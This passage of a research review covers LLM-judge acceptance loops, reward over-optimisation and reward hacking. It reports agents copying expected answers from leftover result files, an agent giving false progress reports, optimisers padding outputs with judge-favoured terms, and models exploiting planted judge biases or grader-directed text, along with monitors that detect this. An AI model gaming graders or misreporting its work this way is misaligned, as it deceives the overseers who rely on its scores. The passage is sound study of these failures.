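Hu and Tang tested new questions in a small experiment on TREC, with three runs of each kind. The loops with new questions accepted 33 rewrites, compared with 16 for the others, but had a smaller final held-out gain (14.4 points, compared with 21.3). They also had fewer usable rewrites to choose from, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hu and Tang offer lock-in as a possible explanation but did not test the cause directly.

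### The case for sequential tests

In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) takes a more favourable view of strict rules, arguing that a greedy loop behaves like a researcher who tests many hypotheses on the same data and publishes whatever looks good. The proposed remedy, also called PACE, works like a bet on each rewrite.

The loop starts with a stake of 1 and goes through the questions that the model answers correctly with exactly one of the two instructions. On each question, it bets half its stake on the rewrite. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 if the rewrite led to the correct answer and halved if the current instruction did. The loop stops and accepts the rewrite as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the rewrite is no better than the current instruction, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that fair bets ever multiply a stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. Stopping early therefore doesn't raise the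 risk of a false acceptance above 5%.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 selection questions and 120 others to check each accepted change. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence that the loop could remove. Greedy loops accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those brought no gain on the check questions. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful sentence. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy result varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

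In a second experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, most of which did not help, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE and a simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions both accepted almost nothing and stayed at the starting level, which suggests that PACE's main benefit came from requiring strong evidence rather than from stopping early.

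PACE can miss ordinary improvements. Eight wins in a row raise the stake to 25.6, which is enough to accept a rewrite, but seven raise it only to 17.1, which is not. A rewrite therefore needs at least eight more wins than losses. If two instructions differ on a tenth of the questions, only about four questions in a 40-question set can produce a win or a loss. PACE did well in the first experiment because the available gain was very large. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.

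The 5% limit also applies to each rewrite separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless rewrites could accept up to five on average. Hu and Tang add that the limit no longer holds if the loop first picks the best of several rewrites on the same questions, or reuses the questions from one generation to the next.

The decline in accuracy under greedy acceptance did not replicate. Hu and Tang's early runs on Banking77 showed a similar loss of 5.4 points over three seeds, but it was not statistically significant. In the planned study, the loss was 0.6 points, and only four of eight runs lost any accuracy. These results show that greedy loops don't always get worse, but ZayxShawn's result may still be correct because the models and tasks were different.

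Hu and Tang tested the published form of PACE only on single decisions. With 16 questions, it avoided the average loss from greedy acceptance but gained almost nothing because it accepted so few rewrites. Their experiments on whole runs used a different betting test and only three seeds, so they don't establish how PACE would do over a whole run.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for strict rules. Its loop edits a document that tells an AI agent how to work and use its tools. The loop accepts an edit only if a paired test shows significantly more wins than losses, and it can count each loss more heavily than a win. It also limits the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break. This rule had a higher final score than greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models. On one set of mathematics problems, the score rose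 from 34.2 to 48.8.

These results conflict with Hu and Tang's, and the reason isn't clear. Tuning may not fully explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues tuned their rule's settings on separate data, while Hu and Tang used McNemar's test at a fixed 5% level, but Hu and Tang's pilot-based rule was also fitted to data and didn't help. The results may differ because the loops edit different things. A long working document can hold many separate pieces of advice, so an edit that breaks some of them may do more harm than a poor rewrite of a short instruction. Running each study's rules on the other's tasks would test this, but neither study did so.

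### Applying the model to single answers

When a loop scores single answers with a judge model, $n$ is the number of times the judge scores each answer, and $e$ is the random variation between its scores. Suppose a model writes 16 revisions that are all exactly as good as the draft, and the judge's scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of one point. If the judge scores each answer once, the best revision will appear 1.8 points better than the draft on average. Averaging four scores per answer would halve this to 0.9.

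Using more prompts doesn't remove the excess. If a loop reports the average improvement over 10,000 prompts, each prompt contributes a winner whose score is probably too high, so the average will be precise but still 1.8 points too high.

ROUGE-L always gives the same score for the same revision and reference, so repeating the calculation can't reveal any noise. A revision can still score well by chance if its wording happens to match the reference closely. Scoring the accepted revision against a second reference not used in the selection would show how much of the improvement depended on the first reference's wording.

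Lock-in should matter less in these loops because most drafts face only one decision. It could still occur when a loop revises the same answer many times and keeps the old winning score for comparison. Rescoring the current answer each round would avoid this if the judge's scores vary randomly between calls.

Selection also helps more when the answers to each prompt differ more in true quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74. If the best answer had been 0.71, selection by even a perfect judge would have improved very little on a random choice.

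### How to report a gain

The simplest remedy is to measure the gain on questions the loop has never used for selection. Hu and Tang compared three ways of estimating how much their 16-question loops had improved after 19 generations. The average true gain was 6.2 points.

| Estimate | Average error | Typical size of error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | +10.8 | 15.5 |
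| The loop's report, corrected for estimated noise | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Gain on 64 unused questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |

Scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 unused questions takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop uses to score candidates. This removes the average bias, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the average gain. With 128 questions, the typical error falls to 4.4 points. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions, and they recommend reporting the standard error along with the held-out gain.

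The correction for estimated noise needs no extra evaluations and almost removes the bias on average. But it was wrong by as much as 8.5 points in a single setting, because it can't account for luck that all the candidates share.

Overstatement can be much smaller than in the 16-question loops. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for good prompts for 11 models on law and mathematics questions. On average, the best prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value that gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist, so some of the gap is the best prompt's real advantage. A fairer estimate comes from choosing the prompt on half the questions and scoring it on the other half, over ten different splits. The best prompt's score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above that estimate.

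Even a held-out comparison can show changes when the model has not changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a starting model twice on 200 mathematics problems, with no training in between, taking one answer to each problem each time. The model seemed to have learned six problems and forgotten nine. Most of these changes came from the server processing many requests together, which slightly alters the calculations. With 128 answers per problem, the model seemed to forget one problem and learn none. Testing the starting model more than once shows how large an apparent change can be without any training.

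Tian, Hu and colleagues' *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) puts a similar check inside the loop. The loop edits the prompts and software around a travel-planning agent and runs each version four times on 48 tasks. After accepting an edit, it reruns the new version and uses the new score as the baseline, so that lucky runs don't inflate it. The smaller of two models gained 14.3 points on these tasks and 13.3 on 72 held-out ones. The larger gained 5.6 and 11.9. The held-out tasks were still necessary because rerunning the same tasks doesn't test whether they happen to suit the new version.

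Held-out questions stay independent only as long as nobody uses them for selection. If developers run a loop five times and publish the run with the best held-out score, they have again picked the best of several noisy results, and they need new questions to measure that run's gain.

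## How loops come to optimise the judge instead of quality

Held-out questions can expose an overstated gain, but they can't undo the effects of training on wrong answers. Random scoring errors do less harm in training because they largely average out over many prompts, whereas a bias favours the same kind of answer every time, so the model learns to produce more of it. Researchers often call the resulting over-optimisation reward hacking.

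### How a small bias becomes a habit

Suppose a judge adds one point to any answer that contains self-praise. Self-praise appears in 10% of the model's answers, and the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of one point. For each prompt, the loop samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. About 34% of the kept answers will contain self-praise.

The answers kept in this first round are still 1.64 points better in true quality than the average answer, compared with 1.77 under an unbiased judge, so people who rated them would see a clear improvement. But if fine-tuning makes the model praise itself as often as the kept answers did, and its answers vary in quality as much as before, self-praise will appear in about 74% of the answers kept in the second round and 96% in the third.

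If the extra point went to a random tenth of the answers instead, 34% of the kept answers would still have received it. But those answers would have nothing in common, so the model couldn't learn to earn the point. In the next round, the point would again go to one answer in ten.

The judge also becomes less accurate as self-praise spreads, although it has not changed. Developers usually compare a judge's verdicts with people's before the loop starts, when only 18% of random pairs of answers differ in self-praise and the bias seldom affects a comparison. After one round, 45% of pairs do. Later the model may write answers unlike any in the validation set, such as ones with self-praise in every paragraph, and nobody has checked how the judge scores those.

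### Proxy and true reward under optimisation

The classic measurement of this process, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used trained reward models rather than prompted judges. The experiment needed too many scores for human raters to be affordable, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place, and its scores counted as the true reward. Gao and colleagues had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the true reward.

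The proxy score kept climbing, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the true score as a function of $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. When the optimisation consists of picking the best of $n$ answers, the true score relative to the start is

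$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ reflects the strength of the over-optimisation that bends the curve down. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the answers are no better than at the start. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it also fit the results of a later test with 60,000.

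Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the model could optimise against them for longer before quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered less. In a comparison of only two sizes, the 6-billion-parameter model started out better and gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between proxy and true score was nearly the same.

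Random error alone can't produce the decline, at least if the error and the true reward are independent and normally distributed. The expected true gain is then a fixed fraction of the measured one, as in noisy comparisons between instructions. The fraction may be small but is never negative, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy trained on. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

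The experiment is limited because its "true" reward was itself a model of the same kind as the proxies, so any mistake they shared would have counted as quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

Loops that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well, although a parabola in $d$ fitted about equally well. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This suggests that when one exploited feature is blocked, optimisation can still push the model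 towards exploiting others.

### How candidates and rounds add pressure

For best-of-$n$ selection, the distance follows from $n$ alone. Rank the answers a model could give to a prompt by their score, and let $u$ be an answer's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A random answer is equally likely to have any position, while the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

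$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With 16 candidates this gives 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Selection therefore makes the answers it picks roughly six times as likely as before, since $e^{1.84} \approx 6.3$. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. It is an upper bound, because selection moves the distribution less if the model often repeats itself or the judge often gives equal scores.

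The divergence grows slowly with the number of candidates and quickly with the number of rounds. If the model could reproduce the selected answers perfectly and the loop selected again by the same score, two rounds of best-of-16 would equal one round of best-of-256. The table shows the resulting divergence in nats.

| Candidates per prompt | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
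| 4 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 4.55 | 7.32 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 7.32 | 11.48 |

A fourth round of best-of-16 would bring the total to about 10 nats, which is as far as Gao and colleagues went with 60,000 candidates. Fine-tuning in real loops doesn't reproduce the selected answers this closely, and each round also changes the model in ways unrelated to the score. Still, several rounds of modest selection can add up to more optimisation against the judge than developers would normally apply in a single step.

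These distances are comparable only within one method. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy score, because much of that divergence has little to do with the reward.

Renewing the judge between rounds should help. Under the simplifying assumptions that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new proxy on fresh human feedback in each of $k$ rounds would raise the final true score by $\beta d \log k$ compared with keeping the same proxy throughout. They did not test this.

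### Loops that only revise

A loop can start to optimise the judge's score instead of quality without any training, because the model sees the judge's feedback and writes to suit it. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model wrote essays, scored them under a second prompt and revised them using its own comments. People rated the essays by the same criteria. According to Park and Choi's summary, the model's scores rose while the actual quality stagnated or declined. Since the criteria were the same, different instructions are unlikely to explain the gap.

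*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found the same tendency in six model families, across four languages and three tasks that included translation. The more the models refined their texts, the more they overrated them. The writing became more fluent, but the translations were not necessarily more accurate, and the models tended to favour text in their own style. Larger models were less prone to this bias, and external feedback reduced it considerably.

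Park and Choi's agent edited the sign-up pages of a web application, and a simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from features such as page size and the number of steps. The agent's false reports of progress fooled even a strong judge, although the judge had been told that decorative additions can slow a page and reduce sign-ups. A loop that relied on the agent's own reports accepted every change, and the harmful changes eventually lowered its result to 19% below the best it had reached.

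Using the simulated sign-ups as the acceptance test led to better results. Showing the agent the figures as well made little difference. It ended with an average of 113.0 sign-ups when it saw them and 110.0 when it learned only whether each change had passed. In this small pilot, most of the benefit seems to have come from rejecting bad changes.

Letting a model decide when to stop can go wrong in a similar way, because the model may never stop, which gives a biased judge unlimited rounds to affect the result. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models rewrite their own system prompts until they judged that no further changes were needed. Both Claude models stopped in every run, whereas GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs. When Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run by hand, the model was still elaborating its prompt after 101 versions.

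The effect is easiest to measure where a program can check the answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. Unit tests hidden from the model checked whether the solutions worked. For a randomly picked solution, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate. For the solution the judge rated highest among the 16, the gap was 59 points, even though the share of solutions that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger judge from the same family reduced the gap to 38 points.

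Loops can also exploit tests that don't use a judge model. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly optimise code against a performance measure that takes little compute. On a benchmark of graphics-card programs, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the measure but not performance on the real task. On a benchmark of algorithm problems, 46.8% did.

### Training on a judge's verdict of correctness

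Zhou also trained models using their own verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 128 school mathematics questions four times each and judged every answer without seeing the correct one. Preference optimisation then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers to 1,319 test questions.

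During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between them widened from about 51 points to 74, so much of it existed before training. The judge accepted 91% of wrong answers after training, up from 65%. The wrong answers had become shorter on average and looked well structured, with mistakes only in the arithmetic.

The accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. This was deliberate. If accuracy is $a$, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and $f$ of wrong ones, its pass rate exceeds accuracy by

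$$(1-a)f - a(1-t),$$

which can't be more than $1-a$. A model that is usually right gives its judge few wrong answers to accept. The results fit this limit.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| 4B model, normal reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
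| 4B model, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

A small gap does not prove that the judge is good, though. With normal reasoning, it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

Other judges also accepted the trained model's wrong answers more often. Zhou found that a Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48% before training, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, 55% were still accepted. Using this unanimous verdict as the training reward made the problem worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once. A fourth judge, not used in training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%.

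Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%. Merely telling it to recompute the answer had left that share at 72%. When Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer and used the result as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy didn't improve. A sound reward prevents this kind of damage, but it doesn't teach a model to solve problems it couldn't already solve.

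The remedy was tested under favourable conditions, because the judge solved 93% of the problems on its own while the format limited the writer to 20%. In an ordinary loop the two are usually equally capable, and committing to an answer doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem. In the programming experiment, committing first reduced the excess from 38 to 23 points for the larger judge but raised it slightly for the smallest. The remedy also requires an answer that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't yet extend to essays or summaries.

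### Planting a known bias in a judge

Nobody knows the true quality of an open-ended answer, and a real judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added their own biases to the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge checked for a single feature, and the reward increased by 0.5 if it was present. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in eight separate runs, one for each feature on instruction following and one for each on health questions. The judges had 27 billion parameters.

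In six of the eight runs, the model came to exploit the feature, and the full reward rose while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The researchers counted exploitation as starting only when the gap between the two scores was growing and the feature was also becoming common among high-scoring answers. Exploitation started as early as step 68, for blessing phrases in health answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in instruction following.

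Wang and colleagues measured, over the first 60 steps, whether answers with the feature were more or less likely than others to satisfy the rubric. In both datasets, the more strongly a feature was associated with satisfying the rubric, the sooner the model exploited it. This finding rests on three runs per dataset, but a plausible explanation is that training on good answers also reinforces whatever usually accompanies them. If the same holds for natural biases, a judge's preference for length or thoroughness should be among the first that a loop amplifies, because good answers are often long and thorough.

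The table gives scores on a benchmark for each task, with IFBench measuring instruction following.

| Training | IFBench, after instruction training | HealthBench, after health training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric judge, no planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| With bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | no exploitation |
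| With bonus for blessing phrases | no exploitation | 43.2 |

On HealthBench, two of the exploited runs still ended with higher scores than the untrained model. A developer who checked only for improvement over the starting point would have missed that the bias had eliminated most of the possible gain. Scores on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers in pairs, often showed little decline, perhaps because that judge rewarded the same features.

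Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs to find when exploitation starts, without seeing the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed and narrows down when. In six test runs, its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed the exploitation in three. Exploitation occurred in all six runs, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

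A rubric can also mislead a judge that applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a medically trained model with its base version, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. The trained model had apparently learned to meet the listed criteria while getting worse on qualities the rubric left out. The reversal is large enough to take seriously, although the judges' overall preferences are also an imperfect measure of quality.

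During training, developers can watch for a widening gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family to regrade a separate set of answers every 20 steps. It tracks how far the training judge's scores exceed the stronger judge's, and how many criteria only the training judge marks as satisfied. This check would miss biases that both judges share.

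### Which of a judge's errors carry over

A judge makes many mistakes, but most of them may do little harm beyond the examples where they occur. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) looked for the mistakes that spread further, using 814 training runs with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" scored 0.5.

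When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised that answer for that one question. On training questions, judges were 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept wrong answers from models they had trained. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

The effect was much larger when a judge wrongly rejected answers to a whole kind of question. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. Llama answered twelve of these correctly, and one judge rejected eleven of its answers. Before training, Llama also knew 187 capitals of former states that were not in the training questions. After training, it said "I don't know" to 98% of them. When those words were blocked, it still got 94% of the refused capitals right.

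The judge gave "Rome", the right answer to a question about the Roman Republic, a 96% chance of being correct. But the researchers had set a strict threshold to stop it from accepting too many wrong answers, so it only accepted answers it rated above 98%. As a result, it consistently rejected answers to one kind of question because it rated them slightly too low.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on the twelve correct answers by hand and changed nothing else. Llama refused 31% of the questions about unseen capitals when none of the twelve were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. Qwen refused 15%, 41% and 76%. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem either, because models trained with equally strict but random rejections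 refused about as many questions they could have answered, though across more kinds of question.

The remedy was to train without a judge. Before training, the model answered each question 32 times, and if at least 20 answers agreed, that answer was treated as correct. Otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. On a scale of 0 to 100, models trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained on the real answer key, and they refused only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals. In one of six combinations of model and dataset, however, the method fell 3.4 points short because the model was often confidently wrong. Developers therefore need some labelled questions to choose how much agreement to require.

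Zhou's model, by contrast, learned from accepted wrong answers how to get new ones accepted. The difference between the two tasks probably explains this. Zhou's answers included their working, which can look convincing on any question, whereas a reply of a few words has little room for persuasion. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer does carry over to new questions. When they rewarded long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Form is likely to be the larger problem for a loop that revises open-ended text, though their study didn't test such text.

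### Predicting which weakness a model will exploit

Testing a judge in advance can reveal many weaknesses without showing which of them matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that a weakness matters only if the model also happens to produce text that triggers it. They define the exposure of a pattern as

$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times \text{FPR},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting model produces the pattern and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it as correct. A pattern that makes up 1% of the output and passes 60% of the time has a higher exposure than one that makes up 4% and passes 10% of the time.

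They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using one of seven judges to compare its answers with the reference. They studied 14 types of response that contain no real work, such as bare claims of correctness or text written to look like an instruction to the grader. The untrained model wrote these only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they mixed varying amounts of examples into its earlier fine-tuning data.

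The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have predicted the first pattern correctly in six of those runs, and the model's own tendency to use each pattern would have done so in two. Exposure also predicted the first pattern correctly in all six further runs, which each had only two planted patterns. It predicts only which pattern the model exploits first, because a pattern that the judge accepts more often can take over later.

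When the researchers added a rule to block the pattern that a model had exploited first, the model began exploiting another only 10 to 20 steps later than before.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The likely reason is that GRPO scores each answer relative to its group. If a share $q$ of eight answers passes, each passing answer has the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An empty response has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one to pass, but about 0.7 if four genuine answers also pass. Loops that concentrate on prompts with low-scoring first drafts, as Chang and colleagues did using BLEU, may therefore be more vulnerable than loops that use all prompts.

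Lyu and colleagues tested a single small model on problems with whole-number answers. In the main runs, planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even though they used the most vulnerable judge.

### Training that did improve the models

A loop can improve a model even when its judge is biased. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training with the judge that had no planted bias improved the model on HealthBench, although that judge must have had natural biases. Scores on a separate writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 4.1 in the same run, so some of the gain on health questions may have come from a trade-off with other writing.

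Yue and Vance also report gains. With a judge set to accept half of the untrained model's answers, Qwen's score rose from 65.3 to 70.4 on one set of questions, from 63.3 to 70.1 on another and from 50.7 to 54.7 on a third (the first figure leaves out one run that refused every question). The same judge and setting lowered Llama's score on the first set from 80.7 to 74.3. Llama had started with more correct answers, so wrongful rejections could hurt its score more and learning when to abstain could help it less.

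Reward quality explains some of the differences. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact match to the correct answer and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's scores stopped inflating. This suggests that the judge caused the inflation, not the training method.

Keeping the model close to its starting point may also have helped. Yue and Vance penalised divergence from the untrained model. Without the penalty, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge. Gao and colleagues found such a penalty no better than stopping early, because the true score depended only on how far the model had moved, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. In practice, both methods keep the model near its starting point, which limits how far any bias can take it.

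Some of the difference is due to chance. Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment five times with a Gemma model, changing only the random seed. The judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. A developer who had tried only one of those two seeds would have concluded that the judge was safe to train against.

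## Ways to check and strengthen an acceptance test

A loop that trains against a flawed judge tends to exploit whichever flaw the model can reach most easily, so after one flaw is fixed, the loop often exploits another. Developers can add checks whose results don't depend on wording, reduce particular biases, and measure quality with a metric that the loop never uses for selection. These measures differ greatly in the resources they require, and some of the most demanding ones add little.

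### Fixed checks as vetoes

A fixed check is a rule that a program applies, such as a word limit, a required format, a list of figures that a revision must keep, or a set of unit tests. When the check is used as a veto, the loop rejects any revision that fails it, however highly the judge rates the revision. If failing only lowered its score, a revision could make up for the failure by being well written.

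The earlier lenient test accepted 240 better revisions and 210 others. If a veto then stops 40% of the others and mistakenly stops 5% of the better ones, and its errors are independent of the test's, 228 better revisions and 126 others remain, so precision rises from 53% to 64%. The veto takes almost no compute to run.

A check catches only the errors its author thought of. In the tablet example, a rule against new negative words would stop "Take the tablet without food twice a day", but it would also stop "Do not take the tablet on an empty stomach", which is good advice. A word limit would have passed the shortened blog post that wrongly placed Kinkaku-ji in Tokyo.

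Fixed checks work best where they cover everything that matters. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts FunSearch and automated theorem provers among the clearest successes of AI research systems. FunSearch ran every program its language model proposed and scored the result, and in theorem proving, software verifies each proof. By contrast, ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded the chemistry agent's work. For essays and summaries, fixed checks cover only part of quality, so the loop still needs a judge for the rest.

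### Vetoes in a production system

For several months in 2026, Wahi ran loops that rewrite the prompts of AI agents. Nine of the ten test suites covered contracts and legal compliance, and the tenth covered code quality. Each suite had between 9 and 100 cases, and all the models came from one family.

Wahi reports eleven kinds of failure but lists twelve. They fall into four classes: biased judging, faulty scoring software, wrong reference labels and reward hacking. One judge failed an agent for flagging an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon. A scoring program crashed on correct answers because they arrived as a list. One reference label required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation.

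Reward hacking produced the largest false gains. Some agents found old result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers, which gave them 100% on a suite where they scored 68.1% without the files. In another case, the optimising model filled an agent's explanations with terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

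In the redesigned loop, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a judge model called the Teacher reviews the draft. None of the three models can apply the change. Before the Teacher sees a draft, a program rejects it if it adds more than one example, makes too many edits, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or changes the required output format. The Teacher can't overrule a rejection. If both the program and the Teacher approve, the loop applies the change, reruns the suite, and reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

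In about 50 iterations, the loop rejected or reversed 13 changes. It reversed six of these after the pass rate fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the Teacher had approved all six. This is good evidence for rerunning the tests instead of relying on a judge's reading of a change.

The other seven are less convincing. In two, the draft contained too many examples, but the drafting model's instructions allowed up to three. Another was the placeholder prompt that once won by breaking the judge, but Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. Wahi didn't run the loop without the checks for comparison, and doesn't report how many bad changes got past them.

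Agents that copied the answers passed the impossible full-stop case, so Wahi now plants one such case in each suite, and a perfect score triggers an audit. This check takes little work and detects any kind of leak, unless an agent copies only some of the answers.

Wahi also tried to improve the code judge directly. Four rounds of changes to its instructions brought no lasting gain, but asking for the reasons before the score raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%. The judge matched the ratings on five more of the 54 code directories, but that was only three more than with its original instructions, and a model had supplied the ratings for 39 of the 54. Still, the change takes almost no extra work and would suit prompts like Phi-4's in STaPLe, which ask for the score first.

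### Order, length and model family

Judging each pair in both orders and accepting a revision only if it wins both times doubles the number of judge calls, but it is worth doing even with strong judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and 12% to 15% of those of the stronger MiniMax models. Reversing the order doesn't help when a judge prefers the wrong answer in both orders.

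The same researchers added harmless filler to answers and measured the judges' bias towards the padded versions. The bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax. Developers can run this test on their own drafts. If the judge often prefers the padded draft, they can reject revisions that are, say, more than 20% longer than the original, or compare only revisions of similar length. But a length cap also blocks useful additions to drafts that are too short.

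Switching to a judge from another model family takes little effort, but it may leave errors that most models share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that shared errors remained when judges differed in family, prompt style or training seed, although family made a measurable difference on one dataset.

### Juries

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. Its benefit depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry about as much information as

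$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers had 1,000 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6.

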